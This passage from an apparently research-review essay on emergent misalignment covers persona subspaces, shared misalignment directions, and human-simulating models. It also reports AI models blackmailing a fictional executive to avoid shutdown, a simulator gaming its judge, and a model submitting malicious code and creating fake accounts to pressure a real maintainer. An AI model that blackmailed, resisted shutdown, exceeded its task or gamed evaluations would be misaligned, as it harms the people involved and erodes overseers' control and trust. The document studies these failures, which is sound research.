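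Finally, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, which had no harmful training. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. At the highest dose, the model behaved worse than the one trained on bad advice.

This is the most direct evidence that a character represented in advance can carry emergent misalignment, but the blocking result has a serious gap. The block also reduced the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach from 90 per cent to zero. If the model never learned to give reckless advice, there were no side effects to accumulate, so we would expect no broad harm under the accumulation account either. Injection doesn't have this problem, but it shows only that the subspace can produce misconduct, which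 might be expected of a subspace defined by recklessness.

Timing also mattered, since removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned cut misconduct by only about a third. Either the trained model could produce the same behaviour in other ways, or removal works less well at that stage. When Nadaf tried to clear the subspace from the model's parameters after training, the subspace re-formed almost entirely, and the same dose as before brought the misconduct back.

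A gentler constraint, which stopped training from changing a related set of parameters, slightly reduced a measure of broad misconduct. It also removed more than half of the model's ability to portray a capable villain on request, a loss that would matter for writing fiction but not for handling refunds. This is one of the few measurements in which reducing a failing clearly weakened a skill, although the skill is depicting that failing.

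### Intent, and bad data spread thin

The persona selection model predicts that training on insecure code should do less harm when the user asks for insecure code. Nadaf found weak evidence of this in the first step of training, which moved the model further towards misaligned answers when the insecure code was undisclosed than when the same code was presented as teaching material. The difference was only about 7 per cent of the total movement, and harmless chat moved the model further in that direction than either kind of insecure code. After full training, the models trained on undisclosed insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and those trained on the teaching version gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, which is, if anything, the opposite of the prediction.

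Nadaf also tested whether spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects does more harm than the subjects' separate effects would suggest. To estimate those effects, Nadaf trained the model on each subject alone and merged the four sets of parameter changes. The main measure was the log-probability, in nats, of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A second measure subtracted the log-probability of good answers from this.

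| Four-subject bad data, compared with | Bad answers | Bad answers minus good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four separately trained changes, merged | +12.6 | −9.2 |
| Harmless data spread over four subjects | +13.0 | +6.3 |

The two measures disagree in the first row because every kind of fine-tuning also made the good answers more probable, and this increase was smallest in the merged model. A model's behaviour depends on the probabilities of both good and bad answers.

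The written answers are inconclusive. Bad data spread over four subjects gave 26.9 per cent misaligned answers, against an average of 15.4 per cent for single subjects, but that gap could easily be chance. A mixture of just code and finance gave 41 per cent. Variety alone doesn't cause the misalignment, because the harmless mixture produced only 1 per cent. On this evidence, diluting bad data across subjects is not a safe remedy.

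Nadaf studied only one model, which had already been through post-training, so the measurements can't show whether pre-training created the subspace. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' early persona vectors make it more likely that pre-training did, but they come from other models, and nobody has checked whether they correspond to the same structure.

### The case against a common direction

Li and colleagues offer the strongest challenge to all this. Their first piece of evidence is that models misbehave less on prompts farther from the training examples. Before training, the correlation between distance and misconduct was close to zero (−0.07), so the nearby prompts weren't just ones that always invite harm. After training, it averaged −0.73, which probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer where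 the correlation was strongest. For the advice datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to misbehave. That doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where they found no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

Li and colleagues also asked whether models trained on different bad data become misaligned in the same direction, as earlier work had reported. They extracted a direction from each misaligned model and compared the directions on a scale where 1 means the same, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

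| Model | Training data compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Format seems to matter more than subject. In a more practical test, an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 per cent. A developer who relied on one universal "evil" direction could therefore make a model more misaligned.

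Nadaf also found that three misaligned models had shifted in nearly the same direction, but all three had trained on advice. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) also used models trained on advice in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, which looked for shared components in versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. They ranked the attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for medical, financial and sports advice alike. Resetting each model's top five heads to their original behaviour cut misconduct from 39 to 23 per cent for medicine and from 51 to 13 per cent for finance, though the test used only nine prompts. These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, who also found close agreement among advice datasets.

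Nadaf's shared subspace did include code, but the two methods differ. Nadaf varied only the description of the speaker, while Li and colleagues took their directions from trained models' own answers. Those answers mix misconduct with whatever else the training taught, such as a habit of replying in code, so two models that share a character might still yield different directions. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require applying both methods to the same models.

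The conflict with OpenAI's result is harder to explain. In GPT-4o, subtracting one feature reduced the misconduct caused by both insecure code and bad advice. Li and colleagues' borrowed direction failed to do this in OLMo. GPT-4o may be different, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder may isolate the character more cleanly than an average over answers. Vetter and colleagues' results fall between these two. A few features reduced misconduct whichever subject had caused it, but in two of the four models, the feature that was best at causing misalignment could not reliably remove it.

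Li and colleagues' comparison with models told to act evil had already counted against a complete switch of character. When they instead showed four models eight examples of evil answers, harm even tended to increase with distance, with an average correlation of 0.43. A character could still appear more in some conversations than in others. Lu and colleagues found something similar in simulated conversations, where a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. Discussions of the model's own nature or the user's distress moved it away from the Assistant, while requests for practical help kept it close.

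Even this more flexible account would have trouble explaining another of Li and colleagues' findings. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question did not change its meaning but could move the harmfulness of the answers by 50 points or more out of 100. Neither distance nor the usual misalignment direction reliably predicted these swings. A stray token seems unlikely to give a model much information about who is speaking.

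### When the characters blur

The extreme questionnaire answers that Costa and Vicente found in role-play are one sign of what they call *persona-model collapse*, in which a model gets worse at keeping characters apart. Another sign is inconsistency, which they measured by asking the same character each question ten times. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, its answers differed by at least four points on the six-point scale for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with 2 after training on secure code and none before either. The model could still follow the answer format perfectly on a simple lookup task, so it hadn't just lost the ability to follow instructions.

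Costa and Vicente then gave 1,000 character descriptions to Qwen3-235B and measured how many directions the resulting activations varied along. Shifting every character equally towards villainy would leave this number unchanged. In the last layer, the number fell by 10.5 per cent after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point. In this particular model, training on secure code also cut the coherence of ordinary answers from 99 to 46 out of 100, so the comparison is between two damaged models.

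Costa and Vicente's questionnaire results also complicate the idea that fine-tuning selects a villain. When the original models played a toxic character, they gave low ratings to caring for others and to fairness. Most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, rated both highly. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a similar split after fine-tuning one model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the harmful versions described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. A liar would also claim to be fair, so these answers can't distinguish a dishonest character from a muddled one. Recording the toxic persona feature while a model fills in the questionnaire might help distinguish them.

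## Models trained to behave like whole people

Harmful fine-tuning can produce a model unlike any recognisable person. Other researchers instead want models that match people as closely as possible, including their mistakes, so that the models can stand in for volunteers in experiments or customers in chatbot tests. If human failings come with human competence, those failings should be easiest to find in these models.

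### Copied misconceptions

Language models copied human mistakes long before anyone tried to make them do so. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were usually less truthful than smaller ones, and the best model answered truthfully 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for a person.

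These answers are inherited failures, which Lin and colleagues call *imitative falsehoods* because they are likely in the training text. When GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643), the error instead came from imitating the training text poorly. Better imitation should make such errors rarer but imitative falsehoods more common, so a larger model can do worse on this test because it has learned its training text better. Larger models did better on questions of the same form that involved no misconception, which supports this explanation.

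The gap between models and people is somewhat exaggerated. More than half of the questions come from a set that the researchers filtered by discarding any GPT-3 consistently got right, and the human figure comes from one participant who could search the internet. "No comment" counts as a truthful answer, though, which raises the scores of models that say little.

Lin and colleagues thought that fine-tuning models to do something other than imitate web text would improve truthfulness more than making them larger. Developers have since done a lot of such training, and it has changed more than whether models repeat superstitions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found human-like cognitive biases in early language models but more rational behaviour in newer ones with more post-training.

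### What models lose when they become assistants

Binz and colleagues measured this change with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to show whether each is an English word. A model reads the transcript up to the key press, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the key the person pressed, whether or not that answer was correct.

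Across three families of open models, post-training nearly always made these predictions worse. The average decline was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, both below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. But the gap between instruction-following models and their base models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while base models kept getting better at predicting people.

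The gap was widest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites people's shortcuts and biases. They also found that overconfidence alone could not explain the gap. Overconfidence should have left the models' most likely answers matching people's answers as often as before post-training, but they matched less often.

An earlier benchmark, *CogBench* (2024), found that training on human feedback made models more human-like. It compared broad measures of behaviour, such as risk-taking, instead of predicting each person's choices, and it tested older models. The two results may therefore not conflict.

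The loss is much larger when people deal repeatedly with the same partner. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. It also tested the models on one-shot games and choices between lotteries. The table shows how often each kind of model predicted people better.

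| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| All games with many rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, from the second round | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches a model how people think one ought to behave. People behave roughly that way in a single round of a game, but after a few rounds they start to retaliate, return favours and act on what they have learned about the other player.

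The theory of reward training predicts a shift like this. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy gives each behaviour x a probability proportional to

π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀ is the base model and r is the reward. (Cicero's formula for predicting other players has the same form.) Suppose that cheated players retaliate 30 per cent of the time, that the base model has learned this, and that raters give forgiveness one point more than retaliation. With β = 0.5, the model's probability of retaliation falls to about 5 per cent, and its predictions of real players get worse. The probability doesn't fall to zero, so further training or a suitable prompt could raise it again.

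Shapira and colleagues argue that post-trained models still have the relevant knowledge, because a model that had merely lost knowledge wouldn't do better on one-shot games. If so, the knowledge is hard to elicit. Even when the researchers explicitly asked models to predict what a human would do, the base models won 105 comparisons to 3.

In the persuasion game, a seller describes a product that may be poor, and a buyer decides whether to trust the message. The human players were all buyers, so the results measure how well models predict suspicion, not whether they would deceive anyone. Predicting suspicion is relevant to the bundling claim because any good seller, honest or not, has to anticipate how a wary customer will react.

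Conversations show a similar loss. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had base and post-trained versions of seven open models write the user's next message. On a measure of similarity to human text, where 1 means indistinguishable, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three sets of conversations, and the post-trained versions scored substantially lower. In one dialogue about planning a trip, the assistant first asked how the user was. The real user and the base model both said they were fine, thanks. The post-trained model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

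Models seem to stay competent even as they become less like people. Developers train reasoning models to get the right answer, and in the Psych-201 comparison those models had moved furthest from human behavior. In one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were also closer than base models' to the game-theoretic solution.

Kang and colleagues recovered much of the lost resemblance by pairing a base model, which drafts several replies, with a post-trained model, which chooses one without rewriting it. This *tandem* reproduced the order of people's conversational moves, such as requests and replies, better than any of the larger models did alone. Base models can also produce harmful content, which Kang and colleagues suggest the second model could filter out. A developer might then keep a broad imitator's knowledge of people without passing on everything it writes.

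### Centaur and the human choices it copied

Some developers train models to be more human-like than a base model. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues did for psychology experiments roughly what Maia did for chess. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The training loss counted only the participants' responses. This imitation target covers many people and tasks but captures little of each person, because it includes only their choices in the laboratory.

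Centaur's average loss on people left out of its training data was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. This means that the typical probability assigned to a person's actual choice was about 64 per cent for Centaur and 56 per cent for Llama. Centaur also did better than Llama on new experiments, including one on logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had kept out of the training data.

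Centaur also resembled people in some ways it hadn't been trained to. People took longer over choices that were harder for Centaur to predict, and this relationship was stronger for Centaur than for Llama. Centaur's activations also predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did.

Learning to choose more like people in experiments didn't make Centaur repeat more popular falsehoods. Binz and colleagues report in their supplement that its score on TruthfulQA rose significantly, and its scores on standard tests of competence stayed stable or improved. One likely reason is that participants in these experiments are mostly trying to do a task well, and their key presses don't convey superstitions or other popular falsehoods. The main tests don't measure manipulation, and the training data gave the model little chance to learn it.

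Centaur also copies people incompletely. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether predicting people's choices shows that a model thinks as they do. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which Centaur differed systematically from people in moral judgements and in behaviour in other experiments.

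### Copying thoughts, quirks and conversation

*HumanLLM* tries to capture more of the person by training on conversations that contain characters' private thoughts and gestures as well as their words. Each scenario combines several of 244 psychological patterns, so a talkative character may go quiet when she feels everyone is watching her. But the characters are fictional, and language models wrote the scenarios and conversations after summarising about 12,000 psychology papers. The imitation target is therefore a language model's version of human psychology.

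On a scale from −100 to 100 for how well a character's traits combine in a scene, the training raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 54 to 70. When the researchers left out the psychological scenarios and trained only on general instructions and ordinary role-play, the score fell to 31.

They also found that automated judges often confuse being human-like with being nice. One character defensively blamed outsiders for a failure, which was the bias the scenario called for, but a judge asked for an overall mark gave the performance 5 out of 100, citing a lack of empathy. Judges that worked through a list of specific behaviours agreed with human experts much more closely.

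The 244 patterns include obedience to authority and the urge to return a favour, both of which manipulators exploit. The project's warning about manipulation remains untested, because the tests measure only how well the model plays its characters. They don't measure how it treats its user or whether the traits appear outside role-play.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to pass as a particular person. It reads someone's earlier messages and writes their next one. A judge model compares this with the person's real message and gives a score s from 1 to 7, where a high score means that the generated message seems more likely to be the real one. The reward is

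(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so scores above 5 earn nothing extra. The researchers added this cap because, in early trials, the model had learned to write messages that the judge found more human than the real ones. That was a failure found by optimisation, although the goal of the training was imitation. It is a milder relative of the robot that learned to knock over its blocks because failing made it look more human.

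Human judges then chose between real and generated messages, and picked the generated one 57 per cent of the time for chats with an AI and 50 per cent for Reddit. For a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning on users' messages, the figures were 49 and 41 per cent.

Kang and colleagues point out that judges who pick the machine as the human much more than half the time can tell the two apart but are mislabelling them. A model can get such a score by always writing the most typically human reply, whereas real people vary. By that standard, the chat model with only supervised fine-tuning, at 49 per cent, may be at least as faithful as the one trained by reward.

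Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that such a simulator could impersonate people or help scale up fraud. They did not test whether it would deceive anyone for gain or had picked up its users' other habits.

### A few choices that changed the whole mood

The clearest case of unrequested traits comes from a much narrower target. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) gave two open chat models 1,000 everyday situations, such as an invitation to a party, each with four possible responses, two healthy and two typical of depression. They trained the models to output only the number of a depressed response. They trained some other copies to choose paranoid responses and others to choose healthy ones.

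The training also changed the models' language. The likeliest word after "I feel" was "grateful" in the healthy version and "tired" in the depressed one. The researchers then gave the models questionnaires that doctors use for depression and paranoia, and measured how much probability they put on answers that indicate each condition. These are the results for Qwen2.5:

| Responses the model learned to choose | Depression | Paranoia |
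|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 13% | 15% |
| Depressed | 88% | 26% |
| Paranoid | 23% | 92% |
| Random | 32% | 36% |
| Negative in general | 82% | 66% |

Training on random choices raised both scores somewhat, so fine-tuning itself explains part of the change. But depressed and paranoid choices produced distinct profiles, whereas generally negative choices raised both scores a lot. This is roughly what we would expect if the choices had selected a particular sort of character. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, a model trained on paranoid choices described a boss who wouldn't speak to it and friends who were spreading rumours, even though it had been trained only to output numbers.

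The evidence has several weaknesses. A language model wrote the situations from a diagnostic manual, so the choices are not those of real patients. The language comparison used only ten prompts about feelings and people. The questionnaires were designed for humans and use fixed answer choices, much as the training did, so the changes in free text are better evidence that the trait spread.

Milano and Marocco also write that the training task explicitly instructed the model to choose the unhealthy option. Based on inoculation prompting, one would expect such an instruction to limit the spread, but it evidently didn't prevent it here. They did not measure manipulation, but as with the outdated bird names, training on a narrow target had broad effects. Centaur also learned only from choices, but those came from thousands of different people, while every choice here pointed to the same kind of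 person.

### Playing a manipulator and being one

When Milano and Marocco told an ordinary Qwen model to act paranoid, it did so but added notes saying that it was an AI and urging the user to seek help. The fine-tuned model was disposed to paranoia, acting paranoid without instruction and adding no such notes.

The same distinction applies to manipulation. A novelist can write a convincing swindler without swindling the reader, and many tests of deception can't show whether a model is portraying a deceiver or deceiving someone itself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a test in which the model plays a secret service agent with a security incident to hide. When the President asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and the adrenaline in his veins,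 as though it were writing a scene.

After prompts like this one, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity. Gemini was much harder to correct when its instructions had identified it as Qwen, another company's model. Smith and colleagues suspect that those instructions changed what the model believed about itself. If so, it was mistaken rather than lying when it misidentified itself.

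They reserve the term *strategic deception* for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A stick insect fools predators just by its shape. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. One way to check is to see what the dog does when its owner plainly doubts it. If it goes on whining, it has probably just learned a habit.

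On this view, a simulator trained to pass as a Reddit user may be more like the stick insect, which deceives without intending to, than the swindler. Smith and colleagues say much the same about image generators that learn to fool a classifier. The scores in *HumanLLM* also suggest that an assistant can portray a defensive or antagonistic person without behaving that way by default. Gemini 3 Pro (85 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (80), both general assistants, portrayed flawed characters better than the models trained specifically to do it, the larger of which scored 74. However, earlier Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write the test material, which may have favoured these two assistants.

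To test whether a refund model is disposed to manipulate, researchers would need to give it a customer with a valid claim and no instruction to play a part. They could then vary what the customer knows. A model that writes "the system won't let me" to everyone may just be repeating a phrase it learned, whereas one that writes it only to customers who haven't read the policy is probably responding to what those customers believe. Both models cheat customers, but the second is more likely to produce a different lie when the first stops working.

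### Breadth with everything else held constant

These studies count against the strong form of the bundling claim for misconceptions and biases. Centaur became more human-like without becoming less truthful, and reasoning models became more competent while moving further from human habits. The claim remains open for manipulation, because none of the models trained to resemble people was tested for it.

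Post-training does not have to make models worse at predicting people. Fine-tuning Centaur improved its predictions on new experiments in Psych-201 by 0.28 standard deviations without lowering its scores on standard tests.

The effect of breadth is harder to isolate. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares Centaur with Socrates, which was trained on social-science surveys, and OSim-8B, which was trained on conversation, social simulation and role-play. The models differ in the breadth of their imitation targets, but also in size and type of training data.

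In an experiment by Wang, Hunt and colleagues, people played attackers who had to guess which of two targets had new security measures and then decide whether to attack. Ordinary GPT-4.1, asked to simulate 929 participants, gave only 19 different combinations of beliefs, compared with 340 among the real people. It also nearly always attacked the target it thought more likely to be protected. After fine-tuning on about 30 people's answers, it gave at least 244 combinations and made that choice much less often. In this case, copying people made the model more sensible as well as more varied, although no version reproduced the statistical relationships in the original study.

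The researchers drew their training data from one, four or all eight versions of the experiment, which varied how many situations the target covered. But the broader datasets were also larger, so the effects of breadth are mixed with those of quantity.

A cleaner test would train two models on the same number of examples from the same sales agents. One would learn only from the agents' refund replies, and the other from a sample of everything they wrote at work. Both would then answer the same customers and write the same report to the manager. If only the second model misled the manager, the broader record would be the likely cause. If both did, the refund replies alone would have been enough to cause it.

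## Blackmail and other manipulation by leading models

Leading models don't come in matched pairs like that, so when researchers catch one manipulating someone, they have to infer the cause afterward. They have studied blackmail most closely.

### An executive with a secret

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at a fictional firm. A model could learn from the firm's emails that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Anthropic uses the term *agentic misalignment* for cases where a model acting on its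 own chooses to do harm to reach a goal or avoid replacement.

The situation was highly artificial. The researchers had deliberately left the models little choice but to fail or do harm, and had seen nothing like it in real use. But the models weren't simply confused. According to VentureBeat, Grok's written reasoning described the plan as "risky and unethical" before the model went ahead. Explicit instructions, including one not to use people's private affairs as leverage, reduced the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

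Some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would pursue the same goal. An assistant that aimed only to finish its work would have little reason to do that unless it distrusted the replacement, as some models wrote that they did. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, which looks more like a character fearing for its life than an assistant narrowly pursuing a task.

The blackmail doesn't look much like the behavior of an ordinary office worker. Most people who lose their jobs don't blackmail anyone, so a faithful copy of them would rarely do it. In a thriller, however, details like a secret affair and a five o'clock deadline are usually there to set up the plot. A model that continues the emails as a story may blackmail as often as characters do after such an opening, which is much more often than real people do.

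### Anthropic's explanation

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Anthropic's safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, whether the behaviour had spread from training on other tasks, or whether the safety training had never covered such situations. They attribute the blackmail mainly to this last cause. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when one of these models was given control of an email account, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pre-training had taught it about how an AI in such a story behaves.

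They think the model most likely learned this from science fiction. Anthropic was blunter in public, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, 2026).

The suspected source is therefore a fictional AI rather than an ordinary person. If Anthropic is right, the blackmail is still an inherited failure, but it gives little support to the bundling claim, because the model would have learned to resist shutdown from stories about machines and to write good emails from people who do so. A developer could in principle remove those stories from the training data without removing the emails.

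Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is some evidence for this account. Kutasov and colleagues saw this in a related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research. They suggest that a different name detaches the model from the character that safety training had shaped. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from, because safety training tied to one name would work less well under another name whatever it was suppressing.

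### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Training on situations like the test had surprisingly little effect. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Training on replies that also discussed the ethics of the situation worked much better, as did training on a dataset in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

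| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the tests, yet they matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and without this rewriting misconduct was 19 per cent.

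Models can also score misleadingly well on blackmail tests if they have trained on similar dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. One explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that many kinds of character would resist a particular temptation, but fewer would give thoughtful advice about someone else's.

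Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change how the model predicted AIs would behave, before training it as an assistant. They trained a base model on invented documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described difficult but ordinary conversations in which the AI kept calm or set sensible boundaries, and the narration explained its reasons. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

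### Whether the cure reveals the cause

The success of stories about admirable AIs shows that pre-training-style text can influence blackmail, but not that such text caused it. The stories might outweigh a habit whether the model learned it from fictional villains, human blackmailers or reward. Similarly, a refund agent may stop lying after an ethics course whether she learned to lie from her colleagues or because of a bonus scheme.

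Kutasov and colleagues also argue that reward wasn't the cause, since misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning. But they chose that experiment's training environments to teach harmlessness, so the result can't rule out that earlier rewards for finishing programming or office tasks had taught models to push past any obstacle.

The starting figure of 65 per cent is better evidence. It appears to come from a model that had gone through pre-training and a little fine-tuning on chats, but no reinforcement learning of its own. If so, a model can attempt blackmail without having been rewarded for it or for anything else. But the chats came from the data Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, so the model could still have picked up some effects of reward by imitation.

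A more decisive test would give the same emails to copies of one leading model saved before and after each stage of training. If the copy from before reinforcement learning blackmailed as often as the finished model, the behaviour would be inherited. If the rate rose during reinforcement learning, optimisation would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also rewrite the emails so that the model plays a human employee whom Kyle is about to dismiss, which would help separate the influence of fictional machines from that of people.

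### Changing what a model reads about AI

Testing whether science fiction is a cause requires changing what a model's training data says about AI and retraining the model from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

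The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it pursue either the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in pre-training | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
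|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model gives the best evidence about the cause. Removing text about AI from the training data cut misaligned choices by about a third in one set of scenarios and almost half in the other, so this text seems to contribute. The filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so we can't attribute the whole effect to portrayals of AI as a villain.

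The remaining misaligned choices might come from what the model had read about people, from text the filter missed, or from guessing, since a model that answered at random would score 50 per cent. The web pages that Vetter and colleagues linked to harmful features included first-person accounts of abuse, which also suggests that fiction about machines isn't the only possible source.

The extra documents about bad AIs had a weaker effect than Anthropic's explanation might suggest. They raised the rate by 6 points in the scenarios they covered and not at all in the others. After all four models had the same fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on these documents misbehaved less than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear concept of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

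The documents about good AIs had a much larger and more lasting effect. After post-training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Competence fell only slightly, by about 2 to 4 points on average across seven standard tests. This is further evidence against the strong form of the bundling claim, at least for simple choices.

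Tice and colleagues trained small models, and only one of each kind. The models chose between two written options, so they never had a chance to write a threatening email. They also had no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which might teach a model to cut corners.

### Desperation

Even if fictional AIs partly explain the blackmail, they may not fully explain it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment with an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and used its activations on those stories to find a direction for each emotion. Then they gave it the blackmail scenario and tracked how active these directions were as it worked.

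The direction for desperation first became active when the model read the executive's own emails, in which he begged a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as the model composed its reply, and peaked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Without steering, this version blackmailed in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding desperation raised the rate, and adding calm lowered it. (The released version rarely blackmails anyone.)

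A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. People do this sort of thing when they are furious. A system that only calculated how to avoid shutdown would have kept the secret as a threat.

The directions already exist after pre-training, and post-training changes how strongly they activate. Human writing about emotion therefore probably influences whether a model resorts to blackmail, although we can't conclude from this whether a model feels anything. Science fiction could also be a source, because writers usually give frightened machines human fears. This makes the blackmail harder to trace to either source, since a model could combine a plot from fiction with emotional patterns from other writing.

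Desperation also increased cheating on programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly. A model might learn how to cheat from reward, while something it learned from people influences when it gives up on the honest solution, so both can contribute to the same act.

### A real maintainer

The executive in the blackmail tests was fictional, but in July 2026 a model put pressure on a real person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. It had internet access and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general-release models.

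In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

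Much about the incident points to optimisation as the cause. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model had one clear goal, and that a mistake in its instructions ruled out the intended route, which made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody was threatening to shut the model down, so it had less reason to act like a machine in a film. Training that rewards a model for solving such puzzles could teach it to keep trying when it should stop.

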